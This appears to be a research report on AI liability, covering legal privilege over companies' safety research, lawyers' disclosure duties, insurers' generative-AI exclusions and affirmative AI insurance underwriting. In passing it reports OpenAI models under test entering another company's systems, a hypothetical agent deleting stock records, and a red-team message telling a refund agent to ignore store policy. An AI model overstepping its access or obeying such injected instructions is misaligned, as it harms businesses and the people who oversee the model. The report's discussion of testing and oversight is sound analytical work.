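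The courts applied different legal standards and considered different evidence. The District requires probable cause for the exception, while federal courts in California require proof that it more likely than not applies. The Chamber and NetChoice point out that the federal judge considered sworn statements from employees that Williams had declined to consider. In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused to step in. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the appeals court found no "clear and indisputable error," which is well short of endorsing the lower court's decision.

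The California courts mainly asked whether the plaintiffs could still get the evidence. But a company trying to avoid harm also needs the right people to see a warning in time. An executive who saw only the edited version of a slide gets no warning from the original, even if a plaintiff finds it in an archive years later. If lawyers talk researchers out of doing a study, there is no original to find. The documents do not establish that Meta's executives missed a warning in this way, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the legal advice stays private under the Los Angeles ruling.

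A later ruling would protect less of what lawyers say about company research. Chief US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in August 2026 that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and aren't privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). The judge still planned to examine each communication separately, and protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. Even when privilege covers a lawyer's instruction to change a report, a researcher could generally testify about what the original contained. Other courts don't have to follow this view. The judge also doubted whether the researcher's testimony was relevant to the trial.

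### Can an AI developer keep its tests private?

Frontier developers also employ researchers to study the harms of their products. A developer that tests every new model before release would have trouble arguing that it does so mainly to get legal advice. California's SB 53 probably makes this harder to argue, because large developers must publicly summarise their risk assessments, and those assessments would exist even if nobody sued. Capital One lost its claim on similar grounds.

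Counsel could still commission a separate test of one suspected danger once a lawsuit looks likely. It is hard for outsiders to know how often this happens, because companies that keep such tests privileged don't disclose them. Schwarcz and Wolff find it easy to imagine insurers responding to greater AI liability by bringing in lawyers to limit it, without making the systems much safer. They base this prediction on cyber insurance rather than on observations of AI companies.

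After an AI incident, lawyers have more freedom to keep findings private. SB 53 requires incident reports to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require an analysis of the cause. Counsel could send the state only the required information and ask the investigators to report everything else orally, much as lawyers do after data breaches.

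Inside a company, the claim that lawyers have approved something can carry weight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described such a claim in recorded testimony shown in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said under oath that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026, citing The Verge). Murati checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

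This is one person's account of a private conversation, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. If it is accurate, OpenAI's lawyers did nothing to hide a risk, and asking them revealed that the claim was false. But the claim would have been pointless unless legal clearance could excuse a model from safety review. A lawyer can judge whether the law or company policy requires a review, but usually not whether the model is safe without one.

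### When may a lawyer warn someone?

Lawyers who learn of a serious danger have some duties and freedoms of their own. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes, treat the company, not its executives, as the client. If a lawyer knows that someone at the company is violating the law, or a legal duty to the company, in a way that is likely to injure the company substantially, Rule 1.13 normally requires the lawyer to take the matter to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary.

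A dangerous but lawful product launch does not trigger this duty. A large developer that ignores its published safety framework violates SB 53, but that could trigger the duty only if the violation is likely to cause the company substantial injury. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so the lawyer would have to point to a larger harm, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

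If the board fails to deal with a clear violation of the law, Rule 1.13 lets the company's lawyer disclose it outside the company to prevent reasonably certain and substantial injury to the company. This does not cover what lawyers learn while investigating an alleged violation for the company or defending it against a claim, although those lawyers are probably the most likely to have seen the worst test results.

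Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets a lawyer reveal confidential information when the lawyer reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm," even if nobody has committed a crime. In most states the lawyer may also stay silent, though Illinois requires disclosure. Under the official comment, harm is reasonably certain if it is imminent, or if there is a "present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. The comment gives the example of a client that has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply.

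An example with invented numbers shows why AI risks fit this rule badly. Suppose 20,000 people drink the water and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it. About 20 will die, and the chance that everyone survives is roughly 1 in 500 million. The lawyer can be almost sure that some people will die without knowing which ones.

Suppose a developer's tests convince its lawyer that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, or 50 times as many as in the town. The comment's wording leaves the lawyer some room to argue that a 1% chance of mass death is a "present and substantial threat." But few people would call the deaths reasonably certain when there is a 99% chance that nobody dies, and other experts might dispute the 1%. A lawyer who went public would risk their career by relying on a broad reading of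 the rule.

Several leading developers are based in California, where the rules are narrower. A lawyer there may reveal a client's confidences to prevent death or substantial bodily harm only if the lawyer reasonably believes that a criminal act is likely to cause it. California's version of Rule 1.13 doesn't let the lawyer report outside the company either. An attack planned by a user would involve a criminal act, but a model that slips out of its developer's control by accident may not. A lawyer who foresaw such an accident could warn the board but might not be allowed to warn anyone outside the company.

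## Which AI losses are insurers refusing to cover?

An insurer that will not pay for AI losses has to say so in the policy, whereas a lawyer's warning about AI usually stays private. Until recently, few insurers excluded AI losses. A liability policy generally pays for any loss that fits its broad description unless an exclusion applies, so an older policy that does not mention AI treats a chatbot's mistake much like an employee's. Coverage that arises this way is called silent coverage.

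Insurers dislike silent coverage because they never charged for it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks." Insurers had the same problem about twenty years ago, Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?*, when they found that ordinary policies covered data breaches nobody had priced. They responded by excluding breaches and selling separate cyber policies. Lyons adds that a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

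So far insurers are reacting more to the losses they expect than to claims they have paid. CSIS cites data from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, that show a 978% rise in the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The count started from a small base and, because it is cumulative, could only go up. In October 2026, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

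### Three standard forms and a broader clause

Many US insurers build their policies from standard language written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026 insurers could start using three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI. All three define it as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses" such as text, images or code.

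A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes losses arising out of generative AI from both parts, while CG 40 48 excludes them only from Coverage B. The last form, CG 35 08, excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from a separate kind of policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

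PropertyCasualty360 (2025), which reprints the forms, describes them as clarifying that the standard policies were never written with this risk in mind. It also acknowledges that attaching one will generally reduce coverage. That acknowledgment helps companies with older policies, because a clause can only reduce coverage that already existed.

W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote its own broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute." It applies to policies covering suits against directors and officers, professional mistakes, and mismanagement of employee benefit plans. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the clause as excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. The exclusion is not limited to generative AI and can apply even if the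 policyholder did not use any AI.

The clause also excludes claims about a company's AI policies and procedures, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management. Directors usually rely on this kind of insurance to pay for their defense in a *Caremark* suit, but the clause seems to exclude suits that accuse them of neglecting AI oversight.

### One injury under each wording

Suppose a chain of hardware stores puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks how to remove mold, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. The customer spends a week in the hospital and sues the chain. In a separate conversation, the chatbot falsely says that a rival store sells counterfeit tools, and the rival sues for libel.

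| Policy wording | The customer's injury | The rival's libel claim |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, no AI clause | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Not covered | Not covered |
| General liability with CG 40 48 | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Products policy with CG 35 08 | Not covered | Outside this kind of policy anyway |
| General liability with Berkley's wording | Not covered | Not covered |

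The last row is hypothetical because Berkley wrote its clause for other policies. The clause would be more likely to affect the chain if shareholders sued its directors for launching the chatbot.

These are easy cases because the chatbot itself gave the bad answer. The case is harder if the chatbot answers correctly and includes a warning, but a store employee reads the answer to a customer without the warning. If the policy excluded only injuries "caused by" generative AI, the chain could argue that the employee caused the customer's injury. The ISO forms instead use "arising out of," which courts in many states read as requiring only some causal connection. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even though the AI system's answer was right, because the employee was passing it on.

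*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same problem in construction. If a contractor uses AI only for a single estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

The word "alleged" makes Berkley's exclusion broader still. Suppose the employee made up the advice without using AI, but the customer's lawyer assumes it came from the chatbot and says so in the complaint. The chain could try to avoid the CG 40 47 exclusion by proving that no AI was involved. CSIS points out that under Berkley's wording, the plaintiff's assertion may be enough for the insurer to refuse coverage.

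Insurers may not win all of these arguments. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and an insurer may still have to defend a suit that combines AI allegations with others, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. If the injured customer also accuses the chain of training its staff badly, the insurer might have to keep paying the chain's lawyers. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret the AI exclusions.

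Marsh objects that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. The objection is a good one, although Marsh arranges insurance for companies and so has a reason to want broad coverage for them. If office workers use AI to draft their emails, manuals and schedules, a very literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude coverage for most of what a business does. Courts would probably resist that reading, but a company would have to litigate to find out.

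### How far have the exclusions spread?

An AI exclusion takes away coverage only when an insurer attaches it to a customer's policy. Before that, ISO publishes the form, the insurer files it with a state, and the state allows it. Reports on AI exclusions often confuse these four steps.

ISO published six forms in July 2025, in the three versions described above. Filings began a month later and peaked at 413 in February 2026, according to a count by the insurance seller Trades Coverage, reported by Rosanes. By 31 July, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions. The number of insurers involved is much smaller, because an insurer that files one form in 40 states can produce 40 records.

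CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Large insurance groups own many separately licensed insurers, so there may have been fewer independent decisions than that count suggests. Insuraviews, which sells data on filings, found that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings it reviewed from early 2026, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

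The approval figure of more than 80% comes from a report by the news site The Information on 23 April 2026. CSIS describes it as the share of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries that state commissioners approved. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* links it to Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. By July, the claim had grown, with LaPorte's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) stating that insurers in all 50 states had won approval. But at the end of that month, Trades Coverage found filings of any kind in only 49 states and the District of Columbia.

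Insuraviews gives a very different approval rate, just over 41%, with less than 1% of filings rejected. The two figures may not conflict, because more than half of the filings in Insuraviews' data were neither approved nor rejected. Regulators may still have been reviewing them or may not have had to rule, since some states let an insurer use a form if the regulator does not object in time. Insuraviews' figures imply that regulators approved about 98% of the filings they did decide. Regulators therefore seldom reject filings, although Big “I” reports that some have rejected exclusions for overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI or conflicts with state AI laws.

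The widely repeated figure of 2,369 also comes from Trades Coverage. It counts the filing records already in force at the end of July, which were 58% of the total. A September headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treated those records as commercial general liability (CGL) policies. The headline might be true, but the count can't confirm it, because an insurer could use one filing to put the exclusion on 10,000 policies or on none.

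There seems to be no public count of policies that contain the clause. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG obtained the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so, according to CSIS. An insurer may file a form to have it ready and then use it only on customers that look risky.

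People who sell related products have been more confident. Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, argued in November 2026 that many companies had lost AI coverage without buying a replacement (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). The filings cannot settle how far the exclusions have spread, and they can understate it, because insurers in the "surplus lines" market, which takes unusual risks, generally do not need state approval for their forms. Some of those insurers were excluding AI before 2026.

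### What ordinary policies still cover

In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. CSIS counts 13 of the 112 combinations as "available," 9 as "limited" and 90 as "excluded," and calls the table a picture of the industry's retreat.

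The 90 "excluded" boxes are weak evidence of a retreat, because different policies cover different things and most boxes in a table like this would say "excluded" for almost any risk. If every one of the 14 risks had full coverage under exactly one kind of policy, 98 of the 112 boxes (88%) would still say "excluded," even though a company could insure against all of them. Judging whether insurers have retreated would require the same table from several years earlier.

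CSIS reports that some AI risks have no coverage under any of the eight policies, and that others need a specialist policy many companies don't have, such as crime insurance for theft of money. Cyber policies do cover privacy breaches involving AI, and employment practices policies cover discrimination by AI hiring tools. General and product liability policies cover injuries and property damage from AI defects.

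However, the table came out three months before the ISO forms took effect. When an insurer attaches CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 to a policy, the form removes coverage for those injuries and property damage if the AI is generative. For a safety-minded reader, this is the most important change because it affects coverage for people physically hurt by AI.

### When an AI agent does the damage

Insurers are extending exclusions first written for chatbots' words to systems that take actions. Insuraviews found that insurers increasingly write their own definitions of generative AI, some of which name autonomous agents. The standard ISO definition probably includes many agents anyway, because an agent built on a language model can create responses. The exclusion applies to injuries arising out of the system, whether its words or its actions cause the harm.

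The definition is less clear for simpler systems. Lyons' machine-vision system only passes or fails each product. An insurer would call that signal a "response," and the manufacturer would reply that nobody calls a pass/fail sensor generative. The standard form may therefore not exclude this kind of repeated error, which insurers worry about. According to Big "I", the presenters from Insuraviews also noticed that the definitions do not distinguish a company's own AI from a vendor's. A company could therefore lose coverage because of AI in software it bought, perhaps without knowing the AI was there.

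Insurers designed cyber policies with human hackers in mind, so these policies may also fail to cover damage done by agents. Suppose the hardware chain lets an agent manage its stock, and the agent deletes the records and closes the stores for two days. A policy that pays only after "unauthorized access" might not cover the loss, because the chain gave the agent access. If somebody else's agent breaks in, the insurer has to decide whether software counts as an attacker when no person told it to attack. That question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test entered another company's systems. Insurers have since been working out whether agents fit their definition of a cyber attacker and who is liable for the damage, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

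### Do exclusions slow companies down?

CSIS predicts that AI adoption in the United States will "undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude it, because many businesses will not do things they cannot insure. But the certificate of insurance that a supplier shows its customers usually lists the type of policy and its limit, and often omits the exclusions. A supplier whose policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion could probably still satisfy most customers until they learn to ask whether AI is covered.

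Others see exclusions as the first step toward new insurance products, as happened with hacking. Some UK insurers are already moving to affirmative coverage, in which the policy expressly names AI losses and sets out when the insurer will pay, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CFC, a London-based insurer, added affirmative coverage to seven product lines in June 2026. US insurers have mostly stayed with exclusions, although a few specialists sell separate AI policies.

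Rosanes reports that separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO excluded cyber risk from general liability. For AI, the exclusions arrived before any replacement from "admitted" insurers, the state-licensed companies that sell most ordinary business insurance. The comparison with cyber gives some reason to expect new products eventually, but they may not arrive in time for a small company whose policy renews this winter.

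Insuraviews expects insurers to write two kinds of exclusion, one that removes coverage for all AI losses and one that makes an exception for AI use that a company discloses and an outsider can audit. The second kind would give companies a reason to keep records and allow checks, whereas under a blanket exclusion, a company that carefully tests its chatbot loses the same coverage as one that doesn't.

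Even a blanket exclusion can make a company more careful, because the company bears the loss itself. In the hospital example, a $75,000 discount was too small to make the insured hospital pay $100,000 a year for a nurse's review. If the insurer excluded the agent, the hospital would get the full $150,000 benefit of the review, so it should either pay for the review or stop using the agent.

A small clinic with only $1 million in assets would probably do neither. The most it can lose on a $10 million claim is $1 million, so cutting the chance of that loss from 2% to 0.5% is worth only $15,000 a year to the clinic, far less than the review costs. Lawyers and economists call such a clinic judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it could owe. Damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. Without insurance, an injured patient would also go mostly unpaid.

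Both calculations depend on the company having read its policy. If Kenneally is right that many companies do not know about their exclusions, those companies will not slow down or take more care until an insurer rejects a claim.

It is hard to find a company that has publicly said it dropped, delayed or redesigned an AI system because of an exclusion. Adoption has continued, including among contractors, who are among the businesses whose policies the new forms target. A 2026 survey by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, found that 38% of them reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. But the growth might have been faster without the exclusions, and many companies had not yet renewed their policies when insurers began filing them. A better test would compare similar companies whose policies renewed just before and just after their insurer started attaching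 the clause, but only insurers have those dates.

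## What do insurers require of the companies whose AI they do cover?

While many insurers were filing exclusions, a few began selling affirmative coverage for AI losses. Trout and colleagues describe two kinds. One adds AI terms to an ordinary policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. The other is a separate policy for failures such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits up to $50 million. An insurer that names AI in its policy has a reason to ask what the customer's AI does, and it can refuse to sell until the customer makes changes.

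### From the application to the price

Suppose the chain of hardware stores replaces its chatbot with an agent that can approve refunds, and applies for an AI policy. Trout and colleagues suggest that the underwriter ask whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely a person oversees it. They suggest the underwriter also ask who manages AI risk at the company and how much that person knows.

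That person should know the "rule of two," which limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read input from strangers, see private data, and either communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The chain's agent breaks the rule because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. The underwriter could require an employee to approve the refunds, or could charge a higher premium.

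Companies often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes on purpose, so the paper recommends testing the system as well. A performance evaluation would estimate how often the agent fails by giving it ordinary refund requests and counting its mistakes. A red team would find out how badly it can fail by trying to trick it, for instance with a message telling it to ignore the store's refund policy. Most of this is a proposal for how insurers should work.

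The proposed price starts from the expected loss, which is the average cost of a failure multiplied by the failure rate and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and divides the result by one minus its profit margin.

In this invented example, the insurer adds 20% for accumulation risk, makes no other adjustment and has a margin of 20%. The fix is a software check that compares each refund with the original receipt.

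| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests a year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share wrongly approved | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Average cost of a wrong refund | $120 | $120 |
| Expected loss | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| With 20% added for accumulation risk | $144,000 | $28,800 |
| Premium | $180,000 | $36,000 |

The chain would save $144,000 a year in premiums, so the check is worth installing if it costs less than that. Discounts in other kinds of insurance are much smaller than this 80% cut. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. With a 25% discount, the chain would save only $45,000 a year.

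The chain might not want this policy, though. A thousand wrong refunds at $120 each are a fairly predictable $120,000 expense, and paying $180,000 to avoid it makes little sense. The chain has more reason to insure against things it can't budget for, such as a model update that suddenly makes the agent much worse, or a rare answer that injures someone.

An insurer can't easily use testing to price the risk of rare, dangerous answers. Suppose one conversation in 10 million leads to a $10 million injury claim, for example because the agent advised a customer to mix bleach with vinegar. With 200,000 conversations a year, the chain has about a 2% chance of such a claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $200,000, more than all the wrong refunds combined. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million realistic conversations without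 such a failure. A red team might discover that the agent can give the dangerous advice, but not how often real customers would receive it.

### Insurance against a worse model

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, sells cover for models that perform worse than expected. It issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. The product, now called aiSure, at first "found few takers" (Banham, 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*), but business later picked up.

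Under one kind of policy, a vendor promises its customer a certain level of accuracy, and the insurer covers what the vendor owes if the model falls short. The insurer Mosaic sells this cover with Munich Re, for up to €15 million. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of such promises, including catching at least 98% of fraudulent transactions and valuing properties within 10% of the sale price. The policy specifies the threshold, and the insurer compares the model's predictions with what happened.

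A model can get worse without anyone changing it. Munich Re slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two ways this happens. Shoppers might start buying different things, so a fraud detector has to classify transactions unlike those it was trained on. Or thieves might change tactics, so that a previously harmless pattern now signals fraud.

To get the cover, the vendor has to supply past predictions and their outcomes. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step review. Munich Re first examines how the vendor built the model and keeps it up to date, including whether the training data represent real use. It then estimates from past performance how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability, so a vendor can lower it by building a more stable model.

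This works well for fraud detection, where a bank usually learns which transactions were fraudulent. It works less well for the hardware chain's advice about mold, because the chain rarely learns what customers did with the advice.

A model can also meet a threshold and still fail in the cases that matter most. If the guarantee is based on the number of transactions, a model that catches 98.5% of fraud meets it even if it misses the largest theft of the year. Mosaic's cover also leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

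Munich Re sells other versions to companies that use AI themselves. Its *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. The policy pays when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. It could be hard to judge in a close case whether a valuer would have made the same mistake, but the policy covers the bank for losses that nobody sues over. Munich Re also offers liability cover for lawsuits over discrimination or copyright.

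### Insurance that requires a certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance together with an audit. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and a company that meets the standard can buy cover at a price based on the audit. According to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile by whyyoushouldjoin, the covered losses include those from false answers, data leaks, harmful outputs and mistakes an agent makes with its software tools. A certified company must renew its certificate every year and repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

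AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps in order to get certified." According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies, daily practices and technology, then tests the system before the final audit.

A certificate gives an insurer more information than a general promise to manage AI well. To address false answers, for example, AIUC-1 calls for technical safeguards, such as filters that check the agent's answers against source material, and requires the agent to pass outside tests. NIST's framework recommends similar safeguards but doesn't require them. Trout and colleagues make this comparison and disclose that three of the paper's authors work for AIUC.

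Other insurers have added AI cover to policies that companies already buy, which requires less of the customer. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a London-based insurer, now ask structured questions about AI governance before granting cover. Recamara (2026) reports in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* that CFC extended its express AI cover to intellectual property policies in September 2026.

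Specialists such as Armilla and Testudo also sell AI cover, and new competitors are entering the market. In November, Cowbell announced a standalone liability policy for US businesses that use AI agents to act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). CSIS calls these specialty products "boutique" and puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for the hardware chain but too little for a company facing lawsuits in the billions.

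### After the chain signs

Trout and colleagues want insurers to audit customers in two rounds, with time for repairs in between, because an agent that passes a test in January may run on a different model by June. A customer that fixes the problems would keep its terms, and one that doesn't would pay more or lose the policy.

Insurers also hope that model developers will eventually share data on how insured companies use their models. An insurer could then see whether a policyholder had switched off the developer's content filter, or whether an AI customer service agent had started giving financial advice.

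Suppose the model behind the chain's refund agent changes, and in the next month the agent approves 4,000 wrong refunds of $120 each. The chain loses $480,000. Whether the insurer pays may depend on whether the policy counts the refunds as one loss or as 4,000. If the chain must pay the first $1,000 of each loss, the insurer owes $479,000 for a single loss but nothing for 4,000 separate ones. Courts have heard disputes over this kind of wording for years, and Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state whether similar errors from one source count together.

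The chain faces another difficulty if the insurer excludes failures in the underlying model, which the paper recommends for now because so many companies rely on the same three developers. The insurer's investigator might run the same requests through the model without the chain's software. If the model still makes the mistake, the exclusion could apply, and the chain would pay for a fault it had no way to fix. A liability cap in the vendor's contract could then keep the chain from recovering much from the vendor.

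Investigators can run that check only if the chain kept detailed logs, so insurers have a reason to require them. But according to the paper, few claims will be large enough to justify such an investigation.

### What underwriters know about their customers' AI

Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, know rather little. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports the results of a mid-2025 survey with 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters.

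Respondents were fairly confident in their customers' risk management. In 45% of responses, they judged it good enough to make the risk acceptable in most cases, and in another 37%, good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss. The other 18% called it inadequate. But the Lloyd's Market Association reports that many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers are "remote" from their customers' use of AI, underwriters collect little data on it, and they often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

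The survey respondents' confidence was mostly a guess. When asked about professional firms giving clients bad advice because of AI, 89% called the firms' risk management adequate, although a third did not know whether the firms were testing their AI properly.

The samples were also small. The survey offered 65 scenarios, and none of the four that the association analyzed drew more than 19 responses. In the scenario where an AI malfunction takes down a company's computers, most of the published percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight people.

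Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys are hard to compare because the Lloyd's underwriters were judging many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars. The association's admission that insurers collect little data is stronger evidence of a problem. Beazley's questions suggest that some insurers have since started to collect more.

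Insurers could also collect the wrong data if they simply reuse their cyber questionnaires. Kenneally, whose company hopes to sell to underwriters, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them (92%), no standard cyber control would have helped, Hinton reports. A strong password policy can keep a thief out of the hardware chain's systems, but it can't stop the chain's own agent from giving bad advice. Public reports aren't a random sample of incidents, and Kenneally had to judge whether each control would have helped, but the true share could be well below 92% and still support the point.

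### Have the conditions changed any AI systems?

The clearest example is ElevenLabs, which makes software for AI voice agents and says it was the first company to put into effect an AIUC-1-backed policy for such agents. AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs's agents in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs also says that one of its customers, which had built an agent to answer questions about property, earned the AIUC-1 certificate in four weeks and made the agent safer and more secure in the process.

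If that is right, the certificate led a company to change a working product. But ElevenLabs sells voice agents and uses the insurance to promote them, and it doesn't give failure rates before and after the changes. It also says that agents on its platform start up to 75% of the way toward certification. That suggests ElevenLabs already had many of the required safeguards and the insurance rewarded it for them.

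The 5,835 tests don't measure the failure rate for ordinary calls either, because they were deliberately difficult and averaged only about 417 per category. They may be a good way to find faults, but an insurer would need a sample of normal conversations to know how often real callers would get a wrong answer.

For the other policies, the evidence comes mostly from documents. Munich Re charges less for a better model, but that doesn't show vendors improved their models to get the lower price. Companies with good models may be more willing to apply. An insurer could test this by comparing the failure rates of customers who had to make changes with those of similar companies that never applied.

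Governments may also want insurance for reasons other than safety. China announced measures in 2026 to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper, easier to get and more effective, and CSIS describes the aim as faster adoption of AI. Cheap insurance can still encourage care if safer companies pay less. But if a subsidy let the hardware chain pay $30,000 with or without the receipt check, installing the check would not lower its premium.

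### Frontier developers mostly insure themselves

The largest AI developers face claims far larger than these policies pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought some cover for AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. The newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount, and the highest figure was $300 million, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). That would pay a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement, at least partly from its own funds. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle future lawsuits.

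An insurer has much less influence over a customer like this than over the hardware chain. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by then, and the $300 million was 0.5% of that. If an insurer threatened to withdraw the cover unless OpenAI delayed a model, OpenAI could easily afford to refuse.

A large company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. The company pays premiums to the captive, which saves the money for future claims. A captive can cover risks that no outside insurer will accept, and the company still has a financial reason to avoid losses because it pays for them itself. But the captive's underwriters work for the company whose models they are judging. An outsider would have a reason to question those models only if the captive bought reinsurance, and only about the losses the reinsurer had agreed to share.

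## Has insurance made other industries safer?

AI insurance is too new for anyone to know whether its conditions prevent much harm, so people who disagree about it mostly argue about older industries. Optimists point to wiring, anesthesia and cars, and skeptics point to cybersecurity. They disagree about regulation by insurance, the claim that insurers' monitoring, pricing and conditions reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it.

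### The case for and against

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurance can make industries safer in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), and condensed the argument for the Cato Institute. To regulate safety, someone has to find out what a company does and what it should do instead. Ben-Shahar and Logue think governments are often bad at this, because officials don't earn more for getting it right and courts see only the evidence that the two sides bring them. Insurers, by contrast, study claims from many companies, share data through industry bureaus, and lose money when they misjudge a risk.

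Insurers have reasons to reduce risks as well as price them. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Once a customer has paid the year's premium, the insurer also keeps whatever it saves by preventing an accident.

One of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples is LoJack, a transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves who know that some cars have one become warier of stealing any car, so each transmitter protects other people's cars too. Owners get nothing for protecting their neighbors' cars, so they buy too few transmitters. An insurer that covers the whole neighborhood benefits from this wider protection, and insurers often give a 20% discount for installing LoJack.

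Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers work to limit moral hazard, but call this damage control because it mostly repairs a problem that insurance created. Suppose the hypothetical hospital would pay for the nurse's review if it had no insurance, and the chance of a serious injury would then be 0.5% a year. Once insured, it drops the review and the chance rises to 2%. The insurer then insists on spot checks, which lower it to 1%. The insurer could truthfully claim to have halved the risk, but patients would be safer if the hospital had no insurance.

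Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers often do better than that. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives some of their reasons. An insurer that teaches a customer to prevent accidents may lose that customer to a rival that can charge the now safer company less. The customer may even decide it no longer needs insurance. Deductibles, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves, make people more careful, but Abraham and Schwarcz count a deductible as an absence of insurance.

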